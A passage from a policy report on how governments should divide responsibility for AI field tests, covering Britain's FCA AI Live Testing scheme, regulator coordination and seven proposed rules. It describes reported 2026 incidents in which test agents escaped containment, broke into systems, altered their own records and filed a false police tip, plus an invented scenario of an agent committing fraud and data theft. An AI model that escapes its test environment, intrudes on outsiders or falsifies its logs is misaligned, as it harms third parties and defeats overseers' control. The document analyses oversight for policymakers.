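Each group of tests lasts about six months, depending on how long it takes to collect enough data. The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time, but the scheme's terms don't require the firm to then withdraw the AI from customers. To force a withdrawal, the FCA would have to use its ordinary powers over the firms it authorises.

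The terms also don't require firms to tell customers they are part of a test, though data protection law or other financial rules might. By contrast, the EU's rules for real-world tests of high-risk AI require informed consent.

### Whether the FCA waives any rules

Joining the scheme doesn't exempt a firm from the rules. The FCA may waive or modify one of its own rules for a participant "where appropriate", but it mentioned no waivers when it announced the second group of firms. It can't waive data protection law, which another regulator enforces.

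The FCA can also give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applies to its system. This may be more useful to the firm than a waiver, because the FCA normally treats a firm that follows this guidance as having complied with the rule. But the scheme is not an audit or a certification, so completing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe or lawful.

### The firms and the findings so far

The first group of seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, began work with the FCA in October 2025. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, started testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company owned by Lloyds, is in both groups.

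Early projects covered debt, financial advice and complaints, according to MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative*. The second group's projects include money-laundering checks and "agentic payments", in which an AI agent pays on someone's behalf.

The FCA has not yet published an evaluation of the scheme. It first planned one for spring 2026, then for the end of 2026, and now plans one for the first quarter of 2027. When it moved the date to the end of 2026, it explained that testing a model can take months.

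On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on live testing but also on ordinary supervision and other programmes, so it is not an assessment of the live testing scheme. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and firms' ability to cope with disruption, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects.

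### The manager who answers for the AI

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to name the person responsible for each key area of the business. The FCA approves these managers, and a written statement lists each one's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can take action against the manager in charge of the area where the breach occurred for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

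Sheldon Mills, a former senior FCA official, reviewed the effects of AI on consumer finance for the FCA's board. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that the regime works well while AI only assists or advises people. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, and harder still when AI acts by itself within set limits. The manager remains accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

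An outside model makes this more difficult. Suppose a bank uses another company's model to decide which struggling borrowers get more time to pay. The developer updates the model, which then starts to refuse people who qualify. The bank answers to the FCA, much as an American broker answers for orders sent through its connection to an exchange. The FCA can ask the bank's named manager four things:

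- Did the bank test the model on cases like these?
- Did its contract require the developer to announce updates?
- Did staff check a sample of refusals?
- Could staff take over when the model went wrong?

The regime gives the manager a strong personal reason to arrange all of this in advance, but it does not help her find out why the model changed. Firms told the FCA in 2025 that some suppliers can't or won't disclose a model's known biases or margins of error, and that some models change continuously without users being able to see it. The FCA later contacted about 140 firms and acknowledged that checking suppliers' AI against a firm's own risk standards is a "challenge", according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

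If the manager took every reasonable step, the FCA may have no individual to hold responsible, though it could still act against the bank. The developer, whose update caused the harm, would normally answer only to the bank under their contract.

Some firms avoid the problem by using only models they built themselves. Others hesitate to use advanced AI at all, because managers don't know what counts as reasonable and fear for their own careers. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, wants more clarity about cases that involve unregulated technology companies. Mills found no firm that wanted to change the regime itself. That is understandable, since the regime clearly makes a firm responsible for what the models it chooses to use do to customers. This rule works less well when the firm can't get the information it needs to decide whether to use a model.

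### What the scheme can't reach

The FCA regulates activities such as lending, investment advice and insurance. A company that only develops a general-purpose model usually does none of these, so the FCA has no general authority over it. A developer may volunteer for live testing, but the FCA can't require it to take part.

The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA and the Bank of England's regulators then oversee the services the supplier provides to the financial sector. Even if the Treasury had designated OpenAI, their oversight would probably not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in a test unrelated to any financial service. Mills suggests that the FCA ask the government for broader powers.

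Unregulated companies also reach the public directly. In research for the review, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA review the use of these tools within three to six months.

The scheme's terms focus on risks to consumers and markets, so they can miss harm elsewhere. If an AI payment agent being tested mistakenly booked thousands of train seats, the FCA could ask the payment company what happened to its customers' money. But the test's risk assessment would have no obvious place for the railway or for passengers who couldn't get a seat.

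### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that issued material on AI in finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), Ofcom (communications) and the Competition and Markets Authority. The other three regulators set up the forum in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The forum is voluntary and has no enforcement powers of its own. Its members can share research and agree on common advice, but each decides its own cases. If a shopping agent leaked customers' data and steered them towards one insurer, the forum could help its members compare evidence but could not order one of them to take charge.

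The forum has begun to study agents. In October 2025 it asked businesses what regulatory problems they had met when developing or using agents. Mills calls the existing coordination excellent but wants the four regulators to work more closely on agents that shop and pay on people's behalf. He also wants them to consider how to involve other regulators. The rail regulator, for instance, is not a member but might have views on agents that buy train seats.

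Mills also recommends that the FCA and other authorities consider a joint plan for AI incidents that affect several firms or authorities. This would do more to settle who acts, because the plan could set out who does what and when to escalate a problem. The authorities would rehearse it, and they could build on the plan that British financial authorities already share for major disruptions. But Mills has in mind failures that spread through the financial system, so the plan might not cover a field test that harmed one small business outside finance.

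### Two proposals for broader sandboxes

The British government proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would let companies test AI in fields such as healthcare and transport while the government temporarily relaxed particular rules. The government asked whether it should run the lab centrally or let each regulator run its own, and took evidence until 2 January 2026. The lab would need legislation to have its full powers.

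In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, which he chairs. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office for two-year periods of relief from federal rules, up to a total of ten years. The agency in charge of a rule would review the request, but the science office could overrule a refusal.

Both proposals would cover far more of the economy than the FCA's scheme. But they work by waiving rules that block a company's plans, so a company that needs no waiver has little reason to apply. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to get permission for the tests that went wrong in 2026. The American bill could also weaken existing oversight, because the office deciding an appeal would not be the agency that understands the risk.

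### Promotion or supervision?

Critics have long suspected that regulators use sandboxes to promote an industry. In 2018, Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, said, "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." Her objection applies less to AI Live Testing than to schemes built around waivers, because participants in AI Live Testing must still follow the FCA's rules unless the FCA grants an exception.

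Still, the FCA chooses participants partly for their potential contribution to growth, which could make it reluctant to stop a promising test. Firms also asked it to keep live testing separate from supervision, which the 2026 terms do not promise. Separation might make firms more candid, but it could also keep a warning from the supervisors who need it, as confidentiality did at USDA's egg laboratory.

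The FCA replies that testing AI with firms has helped it to keep pace with the technology. Firms were going to use AI anyway, and an FCA team that has examined a system before launch can notice problems more easily than one that first hears about the system from a complaint. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, also argues that wider adoption requires trust and proper accountability. On this view, promoting AI and supervising it support each other, which is plausible as long as the FCA is willing to tell a firm not to launch.

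Evidence from the FCA's earlier regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2016, is mostly about the firms that took part. The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms ran tests. In 2017 it reported that about 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards and were about 50% more likely to raise any.

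The comparison is good evidence that the sandbox helped young companies raise money, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer. Investors may have treated a place in the sandbox as a sign of quality, which would make careful selection even more important.

Applications to the sandbox and a related FCA advice service rose by 49% in the latest year reported in 2026, but this figure measures only demand. For AI Live Testing, the FCA proposed to count the firms that applied and tested successfully, describe their models and uses, and look for market effects and "positive outcomes" for consumers. Its proposed measures did not include the number of tests it stopped, the faults it found before launch or the customers a test harmed.

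## A division of responsibility for field tests, drawn from the cases

Governments have tried very different repairs when a risk went unwatched. The table sets each case beside the repair and its results so far.

| Case | Kind of gap | Repair | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG's swaps, 2008 | Mandate covered the firm but not its risky activity; the supervisor also lacked expertise | Congress abolished the supervisor, regulated swaps and created a council to look for gaps | New collateral rules make a repeat much harder; the council's strongest power proved easy to undo |
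| Washington Mutual, 2008 | Two agencies had authority and neither acted in time | Better access to files for the backup supervisor | Removed one obstacle; effect hard to measure |
| Wall Street investment banks, 2004–08 | No agency had a mandate over the parent companies | Voluntary supervision by the SEC | Failed within four years |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Each agency saw only one of two linked markets | Trading pauses and a shared record of orders | Pauses began within weeks; the record took 12 years and still omits futures |
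| Knight Capital, 2012 | No gap between agencies; the broker misjudged its own controls | An existing rule made the broker answer for every order it sent | Easy to assign responsibility, but the accident still happened |
| Iowa eggs, 2010 | Several agencies had warnings or authority and none acted | Egg companies that buy grading must disclose positive tests | Cheap, but covers only those companies |
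| Catfish, 2008–16 | No clear gap | Congress moved inspection from the FDA to USDA | Took eight years; no clear safety benefit |
| Cultivated meat, 2019 | Unclear which agency had the mandate | A hand-off at harvest | Clear on paper; barely tested at commercial scale |
| Engineered crop trials | The lead agency had a mandate but missed inspections and lost track of plots | Better tracking and stricter permits for wheat | A 2015 audit found tracking still incomplete |
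| AI Live Testing in Britain | Mandate covers financial firms but not most model developers | Voluntary supervised trials | No evaluation published yet |
| American AI tests, 2026 | Trigger for reporting set too high | Private terms for evaluators and a voluntary White House accord | Too early to tell |

Some of the quickest fixes involved warning people who could act on the information, such as by telling egg graders about positive salmonella tests. Moving a product to another agency took far longer and achieved less.

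### Where finance and food are poor guides

An AI agent can cross the boundaries between regulators within minutes. AIG took years to build its swaps, and Knight's 45-minute accident stayed within American share trading. According to Anthropic, a research model in one of the 2026 tests scanned about 9,000 internet targets before it broke into a company's web application. Those targets could have belonged to any industry in any country.

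Market regulators also had an obvious place to intervene, because all E-mini trading went through one exchange, where a single piece of software could halt it. The internet has no such place, and usually only the organisation running an agent can switch it off.

AI tests are also harder for outsiders to see than egg sales or reported trades. They happen on a company's own computers, and outsiders seldom know about them until something goes wrong. A regulator also has less leverage over a developer. USDA can withhold the mark of inspection that a meat plant needs, and the FCA can stop a firm from doing regulated business. An American developer needs no licence to test an agent, so an agency would have to rely on fines and orders.

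Crop trials are the closest match to AI field tests, because they too take place before sale and can affect outsiders. But a crop trial has a fixed location, which an AI test may not, and AI agents can alter their records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of theirs.

AI field tests have one advantage over crop trials, where released pollen can't be recovered. A developer can stop every copy of an agent at once and search its transcripts for earlier escapes.

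With those limits in mind, the cases support seven rules for dividing responsibility, though some have much better support than others.

### 1. The sponsor contains the test

The organisation that decides to run a test should have a legal duty to contain it, even if an evaluator builds the environment and runs every exercise. Crop trials are the best precedent. A developer usually paid a local farmer to run the plot, but when ProdiGene's maize came up among soybeans, USDA fined ProdiGene.

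The SEC's market access rule offers more ambiguous support. A broker can't satisfy it by accepting a customer's assurance that the customer's software is safe, which suggests Anthropic shouldn't have relied on Irregular. But the rule puts the duty on whoever owns the connection, and the open connection was in Irregular's environment.

The sponsor is still the better choice. It knows the model best and decides whether to switch off the safeguards. If the duty passed to the evaluator, a developer could escape it by outsourcing its riskiest tests to a small company. The sponsor could pay an evaluator to do the checks, and sue it for doing them badly, but would still answer to the regulator. When a public body such as AISI chooses a test and controls the network, that body should have the duty, because the developer can't check a network it doesn't control.

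American law imposes no specific duty to contain an AI test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what they disclose. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen security throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

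Two months before the Hugging Face breach, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood suggested in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that Congress impose minimum security standards on all large AI developers. They write for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They were mainly worried about foreign governments tampering with American models, so their standards would need additions to protect outsiders from the models themselves.

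### 2. One agency is responsible until another accepts

One lead agency should be responsible for any test that reaches an outsider until another agency accepts part of the case in writing. If Iowa's agriculture agency had needed written acceptance from the federal employee it relied on as an inspector, it would have learned that this employee only graded eggs.

Police would still investigate crimes, and a health regulator would still deal with patient records. The lead would be responsible for matters that nobody else covers, such as whether the test has really stopped and whether the agent reached anyone else. It would need the power to demand logs and stop a test. The Department of Energy had the title of lead agency for power lines but didn't control the land they crossed, and permits stayed slow.

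The EU comes closest to this rule. Its AI Office has exclusive authority over most agents whose maker also made the underlying model, and it must answer a national authority's referral within four months. But this helps only if the AI Act covers the test.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies. Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local he would prefer a new federal AI Safety Institute. Making one agency responsible by default until another agency accepts responsibility in writing goes further than either idea. This rule is an inference from the egg and power-line cases. It would also make clear to every agency which one must act, which is uncertain in the volunteer's dilemma.

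### 3. Contact with an outsider starts the duty to report

A sponsor should have to report when its agent makes contact with an affected third party, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, so the state's emergency office could not count it. The EU's focus on products may exclude a prototype that never goes on sale.

"Contact" needs a fairly narrow definition, because an agent that loads a public web page has already reached someone else's computer. It could mean doing any of the following without permission:

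- entering a system or account, or taking data that isn't public
- sending information that someone may act on
- moving money or making an agreement
- publishing something that others may run or rely on, such as a software package

OpenAI has proposed a narrower trigger. It wants California to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it would miss the false tip in Philadelphia because Claude used a public form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank.

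Arnold and Llerena would go further than a contact rule. They want developers to report stolen models and losses of control even when no harm follows, along with unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and security failures. Their version would probably have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May, when agents used a package server to reach the internet without permission. A contact rule might not have covered it if those agents only read public pages. A contact rule is easier to apply but can trigger a report later. One compromise is to require a prompt report of any contact and a periodic summary of near misses, since Arnold and Llerena think less urgent events can wait for a regular report.

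Someone must also be able to adjust the definition. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed the cyber-reporting law for critical infrastructure, "reportable incident" still has no settled definition. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to write and revise such details.

A sponsor that plans to contact strangers can give notice beforehand, as crop developers did before planting.

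### 4. One report reaches every agency concerned

The sponsor should file one report, and the lead agency should send it to every agency involved. A USDA laboratory knew in April 2010 that a sample from the Iowa barns had tested positive, but the FDA, which oversaw the barns, never heard about it.

SB 53 allows this kind of sharing but doesn't require it. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the emergency office or the attorney general "may transmit" incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, which they consider among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security. They also note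 that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. If the United States signed one, an American agency might learn what a developer had told the Commission.

California could even do without a separate report. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state one. Congress would first have to create such a rule or authorise an agency to write one.

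The first notice can be a short account of what the agent did, whom it reached and whether it has stopped. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice like this when a full report would distract a company from the emergency. The full report could then answer the questions they list, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long detection took, whether there had been similar incidents and when testing will resume.

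Putting every report in one place could make it a target for hackers. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes this worry about Gold Eagle, the Trump administration's clearing house for cybersecurity reports. So every agency should get the notice, while detailed logs stay with the sponsor, the lead and any agency that needs them. The twelve years spent on the stock market's shared record are another reason to start small.

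The idea of automatic delivery to every agency is inferred from the egg case. Arnold and Llerena want wider sharing but leave more of the choice to governments.

### 5. Hand-offs happen at defined events

Responsibility should pass from one agency to another at an event that both can recognise. Harvest is such an event for cultivated meat, but an agent's escape is a poor choice for field tests because it can go unnoticed for months. An event that leaves a record would be better, such as the sponsor's report, an agency's written acceptance or the opening of a criminal investigation.

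Each hand-off should also specify which part of the case it covers. A health regulator might take over the investigation into stolen patient records while the lead agency continues to look for other victims. Otherwise, each agency could assume that the other was looking for them.

Whoever receives a request must also reply. At USDA, the unit that requested crop inspections could have used missing replies to identify inspections that had not taken place.

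The meat agreement is the best model for this rule, but it is a weak one because neither agency can enforce it. The nearest equivalent in AI law is a national authority's referral to the EU's AI Office. Applying hand-offs to accidental field tests is an inference.

### 6. A second agency may act if the lead is late

If the lead agency misses a deadline, a named second agency should be able to take over. The FDIC had this role at Washington Mutual, but the main supervisor wouldn't let it read the loan files. A backup agency therefore needs the sponsor's report on the first day and its own power to demand the logs.

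The deadlines could build on existing ones. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents generally. The lead might get 24 hours to confirm that a test has stopped and name the official in charge, and 72 hours to assign each part of the case, though there is no evidence that these are the right numbers.

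With a fixed order and a deadline, the second agency knows when to act. The lead agency may still work less hard because it has a backup, so the law should require missed deadlines to be made public. Banking law already provides for a backup supervisor, but Arnold and Llerena don't propose one for AI, and applying the idea to field tests is this report's inference.

### 7. Monitoring continues after the test

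The sponsor should keep looking for consequences after a test ends, and the lead should keep the case open. Monsanto's wheat appeared in Oregon twelve years after the company's last trial there. An AI agent can also leave behind accounts, stolen passwords, harmful software or false entries in someone's records.

This depends on good logs. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, its lead sponsor. Crovitz and colleagues recommend that organisations that use agents in their work keep tamper-resistant logs of everything the agents do. A developer testing unreleased agents needs such logs at least as much. SB 53 allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report after learning more, while the EU's voluntary code calls for follow-up reports.

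One company's report can also lead another to search its records, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. A lead agency could require every large sponsor to make such a search when a new kind of escape is discovered. None of these proposals includes that requirement or a fixed period of monitoring. The crop cases suggest that one season of monitoring is too short but don't show how long is enough.

Somebody also has to pay, even if the sponsor goes bankrupt. Insurance could provide the kind of financial guarantee that USDA's auditors wanted from crop developers.

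### An invented test that reaches a bank, a hospital and the police

Suppose a developer in California hires an evaluator to test an unreleased agent on office tasks. The test environment has an internet connection that neither company knows about. Times in the table are hours and minutes from the start of the test.

| Time | What happens | Who must act today | Who would act under the division |
|---|---|---|---|
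| 0:00 | The test starts with an open connection | Nobody has a specific duty to check for one | The sponsor must already have checked every route to the internet |
| 0:20 | The agent opens a bank account in a stranger's name | The bank must check the customer's identity | The bank, as today |
| 0:50 | It enters a hospital's patient portal with a leaked password and copies 40 records | The hospital, if it notices | The hospital, as today |
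| 1:10 | It files a police report accusing a real man of burglary | The police decide whether to respond | The police, as today |
| 3:00 | A monitoring tool alerts the sponsor | The sponsor follows its own procedures | The sponsor must stop the test and save the logs |
| 5:00 | Staff confirm whom the agent reached | The sponsor has no clear duty to report to the state | The sponsor warns all three victims and notifies the lead, which informs the other agencies |
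| 29:00 | A day has passed since the notice | No agency has a deadline | The lead must have confirmed that the test has stopped and named an official, or the second agency takes over |
| 77:00 | Three days have passed since the notice | No agency has a deadline | The health and banking regulators have accepted or refused their parts in writing; the lead keeps the rest |
| Day 60 | The sponsor searches its logs again | The hospital must have told its patients, if it found the breach on the first day | The hospital, as today; the lead checks that the account and the false report are gone |

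Most of the legal duties now fall on the organisations that know least about the incident. An American hospital has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell patients. Banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days, but emptying a smaller account might not meet that threshold. To each victim, the incident would look like ordinary fraud or a prank.

The sponsor knows that one agent did all three things, but SB 53 probably doesn't require it to tell anyone. Nobody has died or been injured, and nothing points to a catastrophe. The act's 24-hour rule covers only incidents that already count as critical, so the risk that armed officers could turn up at an innocent man's house isn't enough to trigger it.

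The division makes the biggest difference at five hours, when the police might still call off their visit and the hospital can block the leaked password. In the real Philadelphia case, the police did not hear from Anthropic for 81 days.

The division addresses the agent's first three hours online only through the check that should have found the open connection. If the monitoring tool had failed, the sponsor might not have learned of the incident for months. A victim could still report it, and the lead would have to respond. Today, California's emergency office can choose whether to review a victim's report.

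### Objections

A single lead agency could grow too close to the developers it oversees. The legislature should fund it, so that it doesn't depend on company fees as Washington Mutual's supervisor did. Funding wouldn't solve the shortage of people who understand both AI and government. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to California's emergency office, according to the study by Ziosi and colleagues. These moves aren't evidence of capture, but they show how easily experts could move between a lead agency and the companies it oversees.

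Defenders of redundancy might object that naming a lead agency encourages the others to stop checking. Under this division, the other agencies keep their powers and receive the same report, so they could still catch a mistake. But if the sponsor's report is wrong, every agency starts from the same error, so they also need information from victims, outside assessors and employees. SB 53 already has a channel for employees' reports.

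Over-reporting is a more practical worry. Anthropic's search found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access but only four serious incidents. A rule that made every connection reportable would overwhelm any agency. Contact as defined above is much rarer, though nobody has published a count across developers. Commentators on Gold Eagle doubted that the coordination centre handling its reports could cope with the volume that AI produces, and in August the government narrowed the scheme to sorting reports and removing duplicates, according to Faegre Drinker. Sponsors could send minor contacts in monthly batches. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company is worse off for searching thoroughly.

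Slowing safety tests could do harm, because they find dangers before the public is exposed to them. The division requires no approval for a test in a sealed environment, but checks and logs take time and money, which would burden small evaluators and universities most. Accidents also cause delays. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations in July, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to The Next Web. A greater danger is that a sponsor will fail to report contact because it didn't look for it, so the duty to contain a test must include a minimum standard of monitoring.

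Foreign tests are harder to deal with. A country can enforce its rules against a foreign sponsor that has staff or customers within its borders. Otherwise, its lead agency can do little more than warn the victims and ask its foreign counterpart for help. If someone downloads an open model and tests it anonymously, agencies may be unable to find a sponsor, and the division of responsibility would then do little except give victims a place to report.

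Lastly, an understaffed agency will miss deadlines however clear its mandate is. USDA's inspectors completed barely half of the inspections requested for familiar crops. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has just joined Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems. These organisations could help by checking test environments in advance. But if developers choose and pay them, they will have the same reason to be lenient as a supervisor that depends on fees.

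### Which agency could lead?

A lead agency needs the power to demand logs, enough expertise to read them, the ability to respond within hours, and a mandate that covers models before release. No existing agency has all four.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Regular access to unreleased models | Can't compel developers |
| CISA | Experience with cyberattacks and some subpoena power | No general authority over AI developers |
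| National Security Agency (NSA) | Deep expertise in hacking | Secretive; hard for victims to question |
| FTC | Can demand documents from most companies | Can choose not to act; not set up for emergencies |
| FBI | Investigates computer break-ins nationwide | Looks for crimes, which usually require intent |
| California's emergency office | Already receives developers' reports | Can't inspect; authority limited to one state |
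| A new federal institute | Congress could design its mandate for the job | Doesn't exist yet |
| The EU's AI Office | Can fine developers that withhold information | Authority over unreleased models in dispute |

CAISI has the best technical case. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its political position looks less secure. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department later removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation. CAISI kept operating, but several federal officials have publicly worried that early access to models would attract foreign spies. Its cooperation with developers could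 also become awkward if it had to investigate them. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates.

The Kill Switch Act would give much of the job to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

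It is unclear how well the bill would cover tests. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the orders as a response to catastrophic harm from a *deployed* model, and says the bill applies to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that was very expensive to train. The published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so its drafters may not have had runaway tests in mind.

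Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead require a review by the NSA, backed by penalties. The NSA could probably judge a hacking test better than any civilian agency. But because it is an intelligence agency, a hospital that wanted to know why nobody had stopped a test would struggle to get an answer from it.

Under current law, the FTC is the most plausible federal stand-in because it can demand documents, but a case about unfair practices can take years.

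If Congress wrote a new law, its choice of lead agency would depend on what it thought mattered most. In the invented test above, speed matters most because the police may act on the false report within hours. That favours CISA as the lead, with CAISI's experts helping to read the logs and the FTC as the second agency. The case for CISA is weaker if the agency can't settle on a workable definition of a reportable incident. If understanding a model's behaviour matters more than responding quickly, CAISI would be the better lead, provided Congress gave it the power to compel developers and protected its independence.

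Without a federal law, California would have to rely on its own emergency office, Cal OES. Cal OES also runs a cybersecurity centre, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which could help it respond to incidents. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and Ziosi and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to verify. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", and Cal OES is poorly placed to find out because it can't inspect developers.
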